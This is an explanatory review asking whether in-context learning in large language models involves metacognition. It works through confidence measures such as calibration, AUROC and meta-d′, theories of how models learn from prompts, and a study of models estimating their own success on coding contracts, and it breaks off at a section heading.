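# Does In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Involve Metacognition?

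## What the question means and how metacognition is measured

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to do a new task from examples or feedback in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Metacognition is monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using the result to report on or control them. The term comes from psychology. For example, a student uses metacognition when she senses that she hasn't understood a chapter and decides to reread it. Since about 2023, researchers have applied the term to language models, and several have used in-context learning to study it, but they disagree about what their results show. A model that learns from its prompt might be monitoring its own processing or only finding patterns in the text, and much of its behaviour would be the same in both cases.

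### Learning from a prompt

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model first turns each token in the input into a list of numbers, called its input embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for every token from the lists produced by the layer below. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. The weights are the numbers that determine how the layers compute these lists. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use, while the hidden states change with the prompt.

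Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, give a small example of a prompt from which a model can learn:

```
hello->bonjour
thank you->merci
goodbye->
```

A capable model continues with "au revoir". The prompt doesn't mention French or translation, so the model has to infer the task from the two finished pairs. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model retains nothing from the pairs if the next prompt leaves them out.

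Lampinen and colleagues would apply the term "in-context learning" much more widely. They hold that some in-context learning arises wherever earlier text helps with later predictions in a non-trivial way. Their test for "non-trivial" is that the best possible predictor that sees the whole sequence must beat the best possible predictor that sees only the current item and its position. Repeating an item after a delay passes this test, as does working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Anyone who holds that in-context learning as such is metacognitive therefore has to say which kind they mean, since on the wide definition the claim would also cover working out what a pronoun refers to.

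### Monitoring and control

The developmental psychologist John Flavell coined the term "metacognition" in the 1970s for knowledge about cognition and control of cognition. One of his examples was a person who notices having more trouble learning one thing than another. Most later work uses a scheme from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which divides cognitive processes into an object level, where remembering or problem-solving happens, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the reverse flow, which starts, continues or stops something at the object level.

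The meta level must have a model of the object level, but not the other way around. Nelson and Narens note that two department chairmen can exchange plenty of information about their departments without either being "meta" to the other. They also allow for a mechanism that monitors without controlling anything. Both points matter for language models, because information constantly passes between components, and a component that registers something about another may have no effect on what the model does next.

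Suppose a quiz contestant is asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" and feels about 80% sure. Finding the answer is a first-order process, meaning a computation that does the task itself. If the 80% comes from something about the search, such as how fast the name arrived or whether "Sydney" kept coming to mind, then the process behind it is second-order, meaning a computation about another computation in the same system. But the contestant could also reach 80% by reasoning that regular quiz players usually know their capitals. An onlooker could make that judgement just as well, because it is about a kind of question and a kind of person. Self-assessment is the neutral term for any judgement of one's own performance, whichever way it is reached. Much of the dispute over language models is about which of these two ways produces their self-assessments.

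### Three claims that tend to run together

The strongest claim in this literature is that in-context learning is itself metacognitive, meaning that a model must in some sense monitor and steer its own processing to learn a task from examples. Supporting this claim would require evidence about the mechanism, because a first-order process that maps examples to answers could also perform well on new tasks.

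A more modest claim is that models can use in-context learning to assess themselves. An experimenter might put a record of a model's earlier right and wrong answers into the prompt and see whether its confidence then matches its accuracy better. The match could improve even if in-context learning is ordinary pattern-finding. It could also improve without any second-order process, since the record is text, and a reader with no connection to the model could use it to estimate the model's accuracy just as well.

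Other researchers use in-context learning to measure metacognition that exists independently of it. In the neurofeedback task, for instance, they label the examples in a prompt with values computed from the model's own activations and ask the model to label a new example. In-context learning only lets the model infer the task, so success would not show that in-context learning is itself metacognitive. Failure is ambiguous, because a model might have the relevant information about its states but not infer from a few examples that the task requires it.

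*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found no clear definition of metacognition for language models and no consensus on one. Some of the work it covers defines metacognition as a model evaluating its own competence from its internal representations. Other work defines it as assessing whether a model knows something, or as maintaining performance by changing strategy when the task changes. Often the term means only that a model revises its output after a prompt to reflect, a use the survey calls only loosely aligned with psychology. The survey includes all of these uses for coverage, which is reasonable for a survey but doesn't help decide whether a particular case is metacognition. The psychological definition is stricter. It requires that one process in a system carry information about another and that the system use that information, but it does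 not presuppose consciousness.

### Scoring confidence

Most experiments begin by collecting a model's answers with a confidence rating for each and comparing the ratings with whether the answers were right, which is simpler than studying mechanism. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table gives four scores for three ways it might have rated its confidence.

| Confidence the model gives | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
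| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 80% on the six right answers, 60% on the four wrong ones | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.0 |

Overconfidence is the average confidence minus the share of correct answers. When confidence is 90% on every answer, overconfidence is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. In the last row, the average confidence is (6 × 0.80 + 4 × 0.60) / 10 = 0.72, so overconfidence is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12.

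AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One way to compute it is to pair every right answer with every wrong one and take the fraction of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, counting a tie as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the model gives 90% confidence every time, all 24 pairs are ties and the AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5, which is chance. If it gives 80% to the right answers and 60% to the wrong ones, the right answer has the higher confidence in all 24 pairs and the AUROC is 1.0, the maximum.

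Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. As the middle row shows, a model can be perfectly calibrated using only its average success rate. If it gives 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, its calibration is perfect even if it has no information about which answers are wrong. So when feedback in a prompt reduces a model's overconfidence, the model may have learned only its average success rate.

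The expected calibration error is a finer measure of the same match. Answers are grouped by confidence, and the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group is averaged across groups, weighted by group size. The model with perfect discrimination scores worst here because its answers rated 80% were all right and its answers rated 60% were all wrong, which gives 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.36. The error also depends on the grouping. If all ten answers are in one group, the same model scores 0.12.

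The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, split it into three parts: a calibration term, a term for how far success rates differ between confidence levels, and a term that depends on the success rate alone. The last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in every row of the table. A model can therefore improve its Brier score just by getting better at the task.

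Fleming and Lau discuss a case very close to the bottom row, a person who is right 60% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every correct answer and 80% in every error. She is badly calibrated, but she is always more confident when she is right. They distinguish metacognitive bias, the overall level of confidence, from metacognitive sensitivity, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A language model may have learned to sound sure during training, so sensitivity is the more interesting measure of self-monitoring, though even a high AUROC needs careful interpretation.

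### Why divide by task ability

AUROC rises as the task gets easier, even if monitoring doesn't improve. Fleming and Lau explain this with an extreme case. Someone who guesses the answers to two-choice questions is right half the time, but nothing in the person's processing distinguishes the right answers from the errors, so no amount of insight would help the person tell them apart. Rahnev (2024) accordingly lists independence from task performance as one of the properties a good measure of metacognition should have.

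The usual correction comes from signal detection theory, a model of decisions made on noisy evidence. For each question, the observer gets an internal signal, drawn from one bell curve if the correct answer is A and from another if it is B. The observer answers B whenever the signal exceeds a cut-off. The distance between the two curves, in units of their common spread, is called d′ ("d prime") and measures ability at the task. To estimate it, researchers take how often the observer answers B when B is correct and how often it answers B when A is correct, convert each rate to a position on the normal curve, and subtract the second position from the first. A language model that answers B on 84% of questions where B is correct and on 16% of questions where A is correct has positions of about +1 and −1, so its d′ is about 2.

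In signal detection theory, an observer should be more confident the further the signal lies from the cut-off. Given d′, the theory predicts how well an ideal observer's confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones. For an unbiased observer, the predicted AUROC is about 0.58 when 60% of answers are right and about 0.86 when 90% are. Two models with these scores would seem to differ greatly in self-knowledge, but they would be equally good at using the information they had.

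Meta-d′ reverses this calculation by starting from the observed confidence ratings and finding the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce them. Dividing meta-d′ by the real d′ gives the M-ratio, which Fleming and Lau call metacognitive efficiency. An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the evidence that went into the answers. If the model with a d′ of 2 has a meta-d′ of 1.4, its M-ratio is 0.7, and its confidence ratings fail to use 30% of that evidence. A ratio above 1 means that confidence draws on something the answers did not use. The bottom row of the table would be an example if its questions had two options each, because the model could then have switched its four low-confidence answers and scored ten out of ten. However, four low ratings would fall on exactly the four errors by chance once in 210 tries, and ten questions are too few for a usable estimate anyway. The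 ratio becomes unstable when d′ is close to zero, so some researchers then report the difference meta-d′ − d′ instead.

Wang, Wu and colleagues applied this logic to language models in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*. They gave models two-choice questions, collected an answer and a confidence rating for each, and estimated task ability from the answers alone. They then worked out what ability a model with optimal confidence would have needed to produce the same ratings, and measured metacognition by the gap between the two abilities. They point out that without a step like this, a model seems to have better metacognition on easy tasks simply because the tasks are easy.

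The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the same models in exactly opposite orders. They also report M-ratios of roughly 0.62 to 0.92 when models stated their confidence as a number, and roughly 0.85 to 1.05 when researchers derived it from the models' token probabilities. Those figures come from different models and tasks, so the way of eliciting confidence may not explain the whole difference. But stated confidence is coarse. In one set of tests, more than three quarters of the confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three values.

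For this method, Fleming and Lau also assume that all the questions are about equally hard, so that variation in accuracy and confidence comes from noise inside the observer. Tests of language models easily break this assumption because they typically mix easy and hard questions. A model's confidence can then track its success quite well because the wording of a question reveals its difficulty. The M-ratio corrects for the model's ability, but it does not show whether the confidence came from the wording.

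### Privileged access

Researchers are therefore also interested in privileged access, which is information a system has about itself that an outside observer could not get as easily or as reliably. Liu and colleagues similarly describe introspection as reaching knowledge that originates in internal states and is closed to external observers. "Closed" is too strong for a language model, since a researcher with the weights can read every hidden state. But researchers can still test whether a model predicts its own behavior better than an outsider can, and the answer will depend on what the outsider gets to see.

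A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's hidden states or input embeddings. An input-only predictor uses only the text or its first-layer embeddings, not the later hidden states. If an input-only predictor forecasts a model's errors as well as the model does, the model's forecast is not evidence that it drew on information about its own processing, though it may have done so. A successful probe on the later layers shows that they contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it.

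Psychologists had reasons to distrust self-report long before language models existed. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher-order cognitive processes. People in these experiments were sometimes unaware of a stimulus that had influenced their response, sometimes of the response itself, and sometimes of the link between the two. In the best-known case, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings, tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, and gave reasons that had nothing to do with position. Nisbett and Wilson also emphasized that onlookers gave explanations similar to those of the people who had made the choices, which suggests that those people may not have used introspection to explain their choices.

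*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981, *Journal for the Theory of Social Behaviour*) disputed that inference. It called the review selective and objected that a match between subject and observer is a confounded test of access. The objection has force, because a person with real access would also agree with an onlooker whose theory happened to be true. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case mistake what the shoppers could have been introspecting on. Agreement with an outsider therefore neither establishes privileged access nor rules it out.

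In 1997 the psychologist Asher Koriat argued that people judge how well they have learned something from cues, such as how familiar the material seems or how easily it comes to mind, rather than from direct access to the strength of the memory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry notes that ease of processing often goes with correct retrieval, but that in hurried reasoning it can create an illusion of being right. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, and then recalled only 49% of the items.

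Cues of this sort also blur the boundary between the two routes in the quiz example. A judgement based on how easily an answer came is second-order, even if only by inference, because it draws on a fact about the person's own processing. The person might instead be judging by how common the words in the question are, which is a fact about the question. The two cues usually go together, so a confidence rating alone will not show which one the person relied on.

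Nelson and Narens treated self-reports as useful data that need explaining. They compared introspection to a telescope. An early astronomer might have trusted the telescope to show things as they are, but a student of optics examines its distortions as well as its valid output. Even a distorted report matters if the system uses it to decide what to do next. This approach also suits language models, but in-context learning adds a complication of its own. The examples the model learned from are in the prompt, so a model that correctly describes what it has learned may just be describing the examples.

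## Theories of in-context learning and whether they need self-monitoring

If in-context learning is metacognitive, an explanation of how it works should include a step in which the model represents its own processing. Researchers have worked on four main explanations since 2021. Implicit Bayesian inference and implicit gradient descent are calculations that would turn examples into predictions. Induction heads and function vectors are mechanisms that researchers have found inside trained models. These explanations are compatible, since such a mechanism could carry out part of a calculation.

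### Bayesian inference over tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, 2021) start from the fact that the sentences in a document are related. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer from the early sentences what kind of document they belong to. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the latent concept. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model that has learned to infer latent concepts can identify the one the examples share and continue with "Polish".

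On this account, the model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it has learned, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

```
p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of
    p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)
```

The last factor is called the posterior. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the concept's probability before any examples (the prior) times the probability of the examples given the concept.

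For example, a prompt might pair film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative", and a learner might allow for only two tasks, each with a prior probability of 1/2. In the sentiment task, a label matches the sentiment of its review with probability 0.9. In the coin-flip task, the labels are random, so the probability of a match is 0.5. Each matching example multiplies the odds in favour of the sentiment task by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After three matches, the odds are 1.8³, or about 5.83 to 1, and the posterior probability of the sentiment task is 5.83/6.83, or about 0.85.

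| Matching examples so far | Probability of the sentiment task | Probability that the next label matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The learner becomes more confident as evidence comes in, but every quantity in the calculation is about tasks and labels rather than the learner. If the sixth label doesn't match, the odds shrink by a factor of five (0.1/0.5) and the posterior drops from 0.95 to 0.79. This drop doesn't require the learner to notice a mistake, because the update would be the same if it had never predicted the sixth label.

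If the two tasks really are equally common, this learner's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Over many prompts, its confidence also separates right predictions from wrong ones better than chance, because confidence and accuracy are both higher when the sentiment task is more likely. So a purely first-order process can produce both good calibration and an AUROC above 0.5.

Xie and colleagues proved that a model that has learned its training distribution perfectly will settle on the right concept as examples accumulate. The proof requires each example to carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the oddness of the prompt, which jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" in a way ordinary biographies don't. They then trained small networks on 1,000 synthetic documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context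 learning failed when the training documents came from a single concept or when the prompt used a concept absent from training. So in these experiments, the networks were selecting among concepts they already had. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) adds that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) later made this account more precise in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*. They analysed a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a mixture of task types. They split its error into a part that comes from imperfect training and a part that even an ideal learner would have. The ideal learner's uncertainty about the task type shrinks exponentially towards zero as the number of examples grows, so its remaining error comes only from the difficulty of the task itself.

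Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, compared trained networks with exact Bayesian answers. In one task, each prompt used a new random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs and revealed it pair by pair. Each revealed pair rules out one output for the remaining inputs, so an ideal learner's uncertainty about the next output falls from log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits to 1 bit when two outputs are left. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, far too many to memorise. The uncertainty of a transformer with 2.7 million parameters differed from the ideal by 0.003 bits on average. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a result about the function from inputs to outputs and do not claim that the network holds a posterior over its own weights.

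Large language models fit the account less well. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a property that every Bayesian learner must have when the order of the examples doesn't matter. After five matches, the learner in the table gives the next label a 0.88 probability of matching. If it invents that label by sampling from its own prediction and then updates, its estimate for the following label rises to 0.89 in 88% of cases and falls to 0.82 in the other 12%. The average must stay at 0.88 because an invented example adds no information.

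Falck and colleagues ran this kind of test on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. Given 50 simulated coin flips, most of the models passed when they continued the sequence for 25 flips but failed more often over 100. With normally distributed numbers, most failed clearly even on short continuations. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly with added data than a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They use the term "introspective hallucinations" for the drift in a model's predictions after it samples from itself, which involves no introspection in the psychological sense. The models are now several generations old, but good average predictions alone are still not enough to infer Bayesian behaviour, as *Learning Source Structure* (2026) also warns.

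Some in-context learning also looks abrupt. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) explains this as a search through a discrete set of hypotheses, in which the model's behaviour changes suddenly when a different hypothesis takes over. The change might look like a moment of insight, but the model can compare hypotheses with the data without monitoring its own search.

### Induction heads and function vectors

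Transformers move information between tokens through components called attention heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and copies in information mainly from those with high weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains the invented name "Zorbel Kint" and "Zorbel" appears again later, an induction head attends to the token that followed "Zorbel" the first time and makes "Kint" more likely. The name can be new to the model, so the model has learned it from the context. But the procedure uses only tokens and their positions, and a simple text-search program could do the same.

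Olsson and colleagues found that, in small models, induction heads appeared during training at about the time in-context learning improved, and that removing these heads made in-context learning worse. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure is closer to the broad definition of in-context learning that Lampinen and colleagues favour than to learning a task from a few examples.

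Research groups led by Roee Hendel and Eric Todd independently proposed a different mechanism for few-shot learning, the function vector, a compact representation of a task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) describes how to find the attention heads that carry one. Researchers run a model on many prompts for the same task, such as translating English words into French, and record each head's average output. They then shuffle the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace one head's output with its recorded average. If the correct translation becomes more probable, that head carries information about the task. Adding function vectors to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without examples.

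Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured accuracy on prompts with ten examples. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Disabling induction heads seemed to matter too, but some of those heads also carried function vectors. When they spared the top function-vector heads, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as disabling heads at random. On the older measure, which compares a model's loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from using different measures.

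The two mechanisms are related. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and they speculate that simple copying helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies heads that continue patterns of abstract variables instead of particular words, and suggests that their outputs can be thought of as function vectors. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy whole concepts spanning several tokens, alongside heads that copy single tokens.

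A function vector resembles metacognitive control more than an induction head does, because it affects which task the later layers perform. But a device can select a task without monitoring it, as a washing machine dial selects a programme without registering whether the clothes are getting clean. In Nelson and Narens's framework, control comes from a level that contains a model of the level below. A vector for translating into French represents a relation between words, and no experiment with function vectors indicates that it also represents how the translation is going.

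Function vectors may also be one way for a network to carry the result of Bayesian inference. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses one Bayesian model for both learning from examples and activation steering, in which a researcher changes a language model's behaviour by altering its hidden states directly. If this account is right, examples and an added vector both change which concept the language model acts on, and neither requires it to examine its own processing.

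### Implicit gradient descent

Gradient descent, the usual procedure for training a network, compares the network's predictions with the right answers and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. In 2022, groups led by Johannes von Oswald and Ekin Akyürek investigated whether a transformer could run a similar learning procedure inside its activations while its weights stayed fixed.

A learner might see the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) in a prompt and have to predict the output for 3. It assumes that the output is the input times some slope, and starts with a slope of 0. It predicts 0 for both examples, so its errors are 2 and 4. It multiplies each error by its input and adds the results, which gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10, then raises the slope by a tenth of that, to 1. The errors are now 1 and 2, and repeating the step raises the slope to 1.5, then to 1.75. The prediction for 3 rises from 0 to 3,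 4.5 and 5.25, and would approach 6 with more steps. A transformer could carry out successive steps in successive layers and hold the intermediate results in its hidden states.

This explanation comes closest to including self-monitoring, since an error compares the right answer with the learner's own provisional prediction. The first step hardly supports that reading, because every prediction is 0 and the errors are just the labels. From the second step on, the learner's earlier output does affect what it does next. But the least-squares formula gives the same answer without computing any errors: the slope is (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (1² + 2²) = 2. Someone who saw only the final prediction could not tell which procedure had produced it.

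According to Wakayama and Suzuki's review, transformers, often simplified ones, can implement gradient-descent steps and least squares, and sometimes come close to ideal Bayesian performance on linear problems. This is good evidence about what the architecture can do, but weaker evidence about what a large language model does with examples in ordinary language. Wakayama and Suzuki's own theory doesn't assume any particular algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small transformer on linear regression and found that its predictions were close to the exact Bayesian ones. But different procedures can give very similar answers on such problems, so finding out whether a model computes errors while making its predictions requires examining its internal computations.

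### Learning to learn

Lampinen and colleagues describe in-context learning as the inner of two loops. The outer loop is training, which changes the model's weights over a vast number of texts. The inner loop takes place within a single prompt and does not change the weights. Researchers call this arrangement meta-learning, or learning how to learn, because the outer loop produces a system that can itself learn.

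In meta-learning, "meta" means that one learning process produces or improves another, while in metacognition it means that one process represents another. Someone who knows Spanish and Italian will usually pick up Portuguese faster than someone who knows neither, but perhaps only because the vocabularies overlap. If she notices that she keeps forgetting words she learned from flashcards and switches to reading novels, she is using metacognition.

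In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 five related tasks in a row within one prompt and tested whether it learned the later ones better.

In their simplest experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues told GPT-3 about five machines that each turned an input number into an output number. GPT-3 was given up to five input-output pairs per machine and had to predict outputs. The researchers had noticed that it tended to predict positive outputs that increased with the input, so they made the true outputs negative and decreasing, with slopes averaging −2 and intercepts near −100. Over 100 simulations, GPT-3's error fell both as it received more pairs for one machine and as it moved on to later machines. The first effect was more than twice as large as the second.

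Coda-Forno and colleagues then tested why GPT-3 improved. Before each new machine, they had it generate predictions for 20 evenly spaced inputs to see what kind of function the predictions followed. After two machines the predicted functions were decreasing and negative, and after three their intercept had moved towards −100. The researchers describe this as a change in the model's priors.

In another experiment, GPT-3 made ten choices between two slot machines in each of five imaginary casinos. Its choices improved from one casino to the next. By the fifth, it roughly matched a simple strategy of always picking the machine with the higher estimated payout, but did slightly worse than an algorithm that also favors exploring uncertain options. Its average estimate of a new machine's payout fell from 545 points to 6.5, against a true average of 0. It also changed its strategy, choosing the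 machine with the better record more consistently in later casinos.

The improvement also appeared on 42 real datasets. After practice on other datasets, GPT-3 matched Bayesian linear regression and did slightly worse than a random forest, a standard machine-learning method. Most of the gain came before it saw any examples from the new dataset, which Coda-Forno and colleagues attribute partly to GPT-3 having learned the usual range of outputs. It also predicted better when a new case resembled the earlier ones. GPT-4 showed the same pattern but performed slightly worse than GPT-3.

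None of these results involves self-assessment, because GPT-3 learned what machines and datasets tend to be like. The learner in the film-review example could improve in the same way if it also had to estimate how common each task is. Suppose it starts with no view about this and then sees four prompts, all of them sentiment tasks. Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that the next one is a sentiment task at (4 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 5/6. A single matching example then raises that probability to 0.90, whereas without the earlier prompts it would reach only 0.64. The learner now learns faster, even though the calculation includes no information about the learner itself.

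The casino experiment comes somewhat closer, since the prompt includes the results of GPT-3's own choices. But Coda-Forno and colleagues asked GPT-3 how rewarding it expected a machine to be, and anyone reading those results could form the same expectations. To test self-assessment, they would have had to ask something like how likely GPT-3 was to choose the better machine, then compare its answers with its choices.

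### Whether tracking uncertainty is already monitoring

One could object that this standard is too strict. In the film-review example, the probabilities 0.85 and 0.15 are about the two tasks, but they are also a state of the learner, and the learner could compute how uncertain that state is. The usual measure is entropy, which is 1 bit when the two tasks are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. It falls from 0.94 bits after one matching example to 0.60 after three and 0.29 after five. A learner could ask for another example whenever its entropy was above 0.5 bits. On a generous reading of Nelson and Narens, this would count as both monitoring and control, because one part of the learner tracks another part's progress and uses that information to decide whether to continue.

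Small transformers contain information of this sort. Agarwal and colleagues trained probes to read the exact Bayesian entropy from hidden states, and found that low-dimensional patterns inside the networks varied with it. However, this entropy need not describe the network itself. In the matching task, an ideal learner's uncertainty about a new input depends only on how many pairs the prompt has already revealed, so a network could represent it by counting pairs. The probes also don't show that any later step uses the entropy.

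The errors in gradient descent raise a similar problem. They depend on the learner's own provisional output and change what it does next, which is more than the Bayesian calculation requires. If every error signal counts as monitoring, a transformer running gradient descent has a minimal kind of metacognition, and so does a thermostat that compares its setting with a room temperature that its own heating has changed. A stricter standard would require the system to represent how well its processing is going, separately from the correction itself, and to be able to use that information for something else, such as reporting doubt or declining to answer. This standard fits psychological usage better, though the boundary is partly a matter of definition.

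A stronger objection is that a theory working without self-monitoring does not show that trained models lack it. The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that the model predicts its training text perfectly, but does not specify how the network does this. Two networks could make the same predictions from the same prompts even if only one had a component that estimated the reliability of its other components. Falck and colleagues also found that real language models depart from the Bayesian ideal, so an explanation of the ideal learner can't fully explain them. These departures are not evidence of monitoring, since a poor approximation to a first-order calculation would also produce them.

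The theories remove one argument for metacognition, that a model must monitor itself to learn new tasks or become more confident with evidence. Trained models might still have a separate monitoring circuit, which is a question about their internal mechanisms. Behavioural tests can still help if they include questions about the model's performance as well as about the task.

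## Whether models judge themselves better after seeing their own successes and failures

Researchers can test whether a language model learns about its own ability from experience by letting it attempt some tasks, leaving the results in its prompt and asking how likely it is to succeed at the next one. If its estimates improve, the model has learned something from those results, though perhaps only its overall failure rate.

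### Nine coding contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, at first without showing them any record of their results. Each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, and attempted the tasks separately. All the models were overconfident, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their estimates distinguished to some extent between tasks they could and couldn't solve.

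The researchers then turned some of these tasks into work contracts. They cast the model as a software contractor and offered it nine contracts, one at a time. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining a contract cost nothing. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether the program passed its tests. The earlier tasks, decisions, programs and results stayed in the prompt, along with the running profit. Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, because those models could otherwise have solved a task before estimating their chance of solving it.

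Each contract had a 50% chance of being one the model could do. Barkan and colleagues picked 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts drawn from these two groups can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and the researchers used each pattern once. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the sequences were built, so the researchers replaced any task that didn't fit for these two models.

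A model that accepts every contract gains a dollar half the time and loses a dollar half the time, so its expected profit is $0. A model that declines every contract also earns nothing. A model with perfect self-knowledge would accept only the half it could do and earn $1 on each, which averages $0.50 per contract offered, or $4.50 over the whole sequence.

The models responded to their results very differently. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as the sequence went on. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, as a model with perfect self-knowledge would, and its profits had risen. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 increased their profits the most. More capable models generally learned more from experience, though Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

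Discrimination barely improved between the first and ninth contracts, with AUROC rising slightly for most models and falling for several of the smaller ones. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve, even though its behaviour changed so much. All the models remained overconfident, with average estimates still above 50% on the ninth contract.

### How profit can rise when discrimination does not

A model can't increase its profit by declining contracts at random, because it would lose good contracts as often as bad ones. Its expected profit per contract is half the difference between the share of solvable contracts it accepts and the share of unsolvable contracts it accepts. But a model that can already partly tell the two apart may be wasting this ability by accepting nearly everything.

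The signal detection model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model's internal signal separates solvable from unsolvable tasks with a d′ of 1 (an AUROC of about 0.76). The table compares two cut-offs for such a model with three simpler policies.

| Policy | Solvable contracts accepted | Unsolvable contracts accepted | All contracts accepted | Profit per contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
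| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | $0.00 |
| Accept half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | $0.00 |
| d′ of 1, low cut-off | 98% | 84% | 91% | $0.07 |
| d′ of 1, middle cut-off | 69% | 31% | 50% | $0.19 |
| Perfect self-knowledge | 100% | 0% | 50% | $0.50 |

Raising the cut-off nearly triples the profit, although the AUROC stays at 0.76. Barkan and colleagues say profits in their own results rose mainly because models accepted fewer contracts, and only slightly because they got better at telling which tasks they would complete. In Fleming and Lau's terms, the models mostly changed their bias rather than their sensitivity.

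Acceptance rates also fell much more than stated confidence did. This can happen if a model's estimates are just above its cut-off for accepting. For example, a model might accept any contract it gives at least an 80% chance of success, and give most contracts about 85%. If its estimates drop by seven points, it will decline most contracts while still being far too optimistic about them.

Barkan and colleagues looked for such cut-offs by grouping each model's decisions by how much money it had made so far, then finding the cut-off in each group that best separated accepted from declined contracts. These cut-offs correctly classified nearly all decisions. They also indicate how cautious a model is. At the cut-off p, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so p times the value of gaining a dollar equals (1 − p) times the cost of losing one. With a cut-off of 80%, losing a dollar counts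 0.80/0.20 = 4 times as much as gaining one. A contractor who cared only about average profit would use a cut-off of 50%. All the tested models were risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, but that the estimates were too high.

This consistency may not reflect self-knowledge, because the model wrote its estimate before its decision in the same reply. It could have based the decision on the number it had just written, even if that number had little to do with any internal signal of confidence.

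### What a record of results can teach

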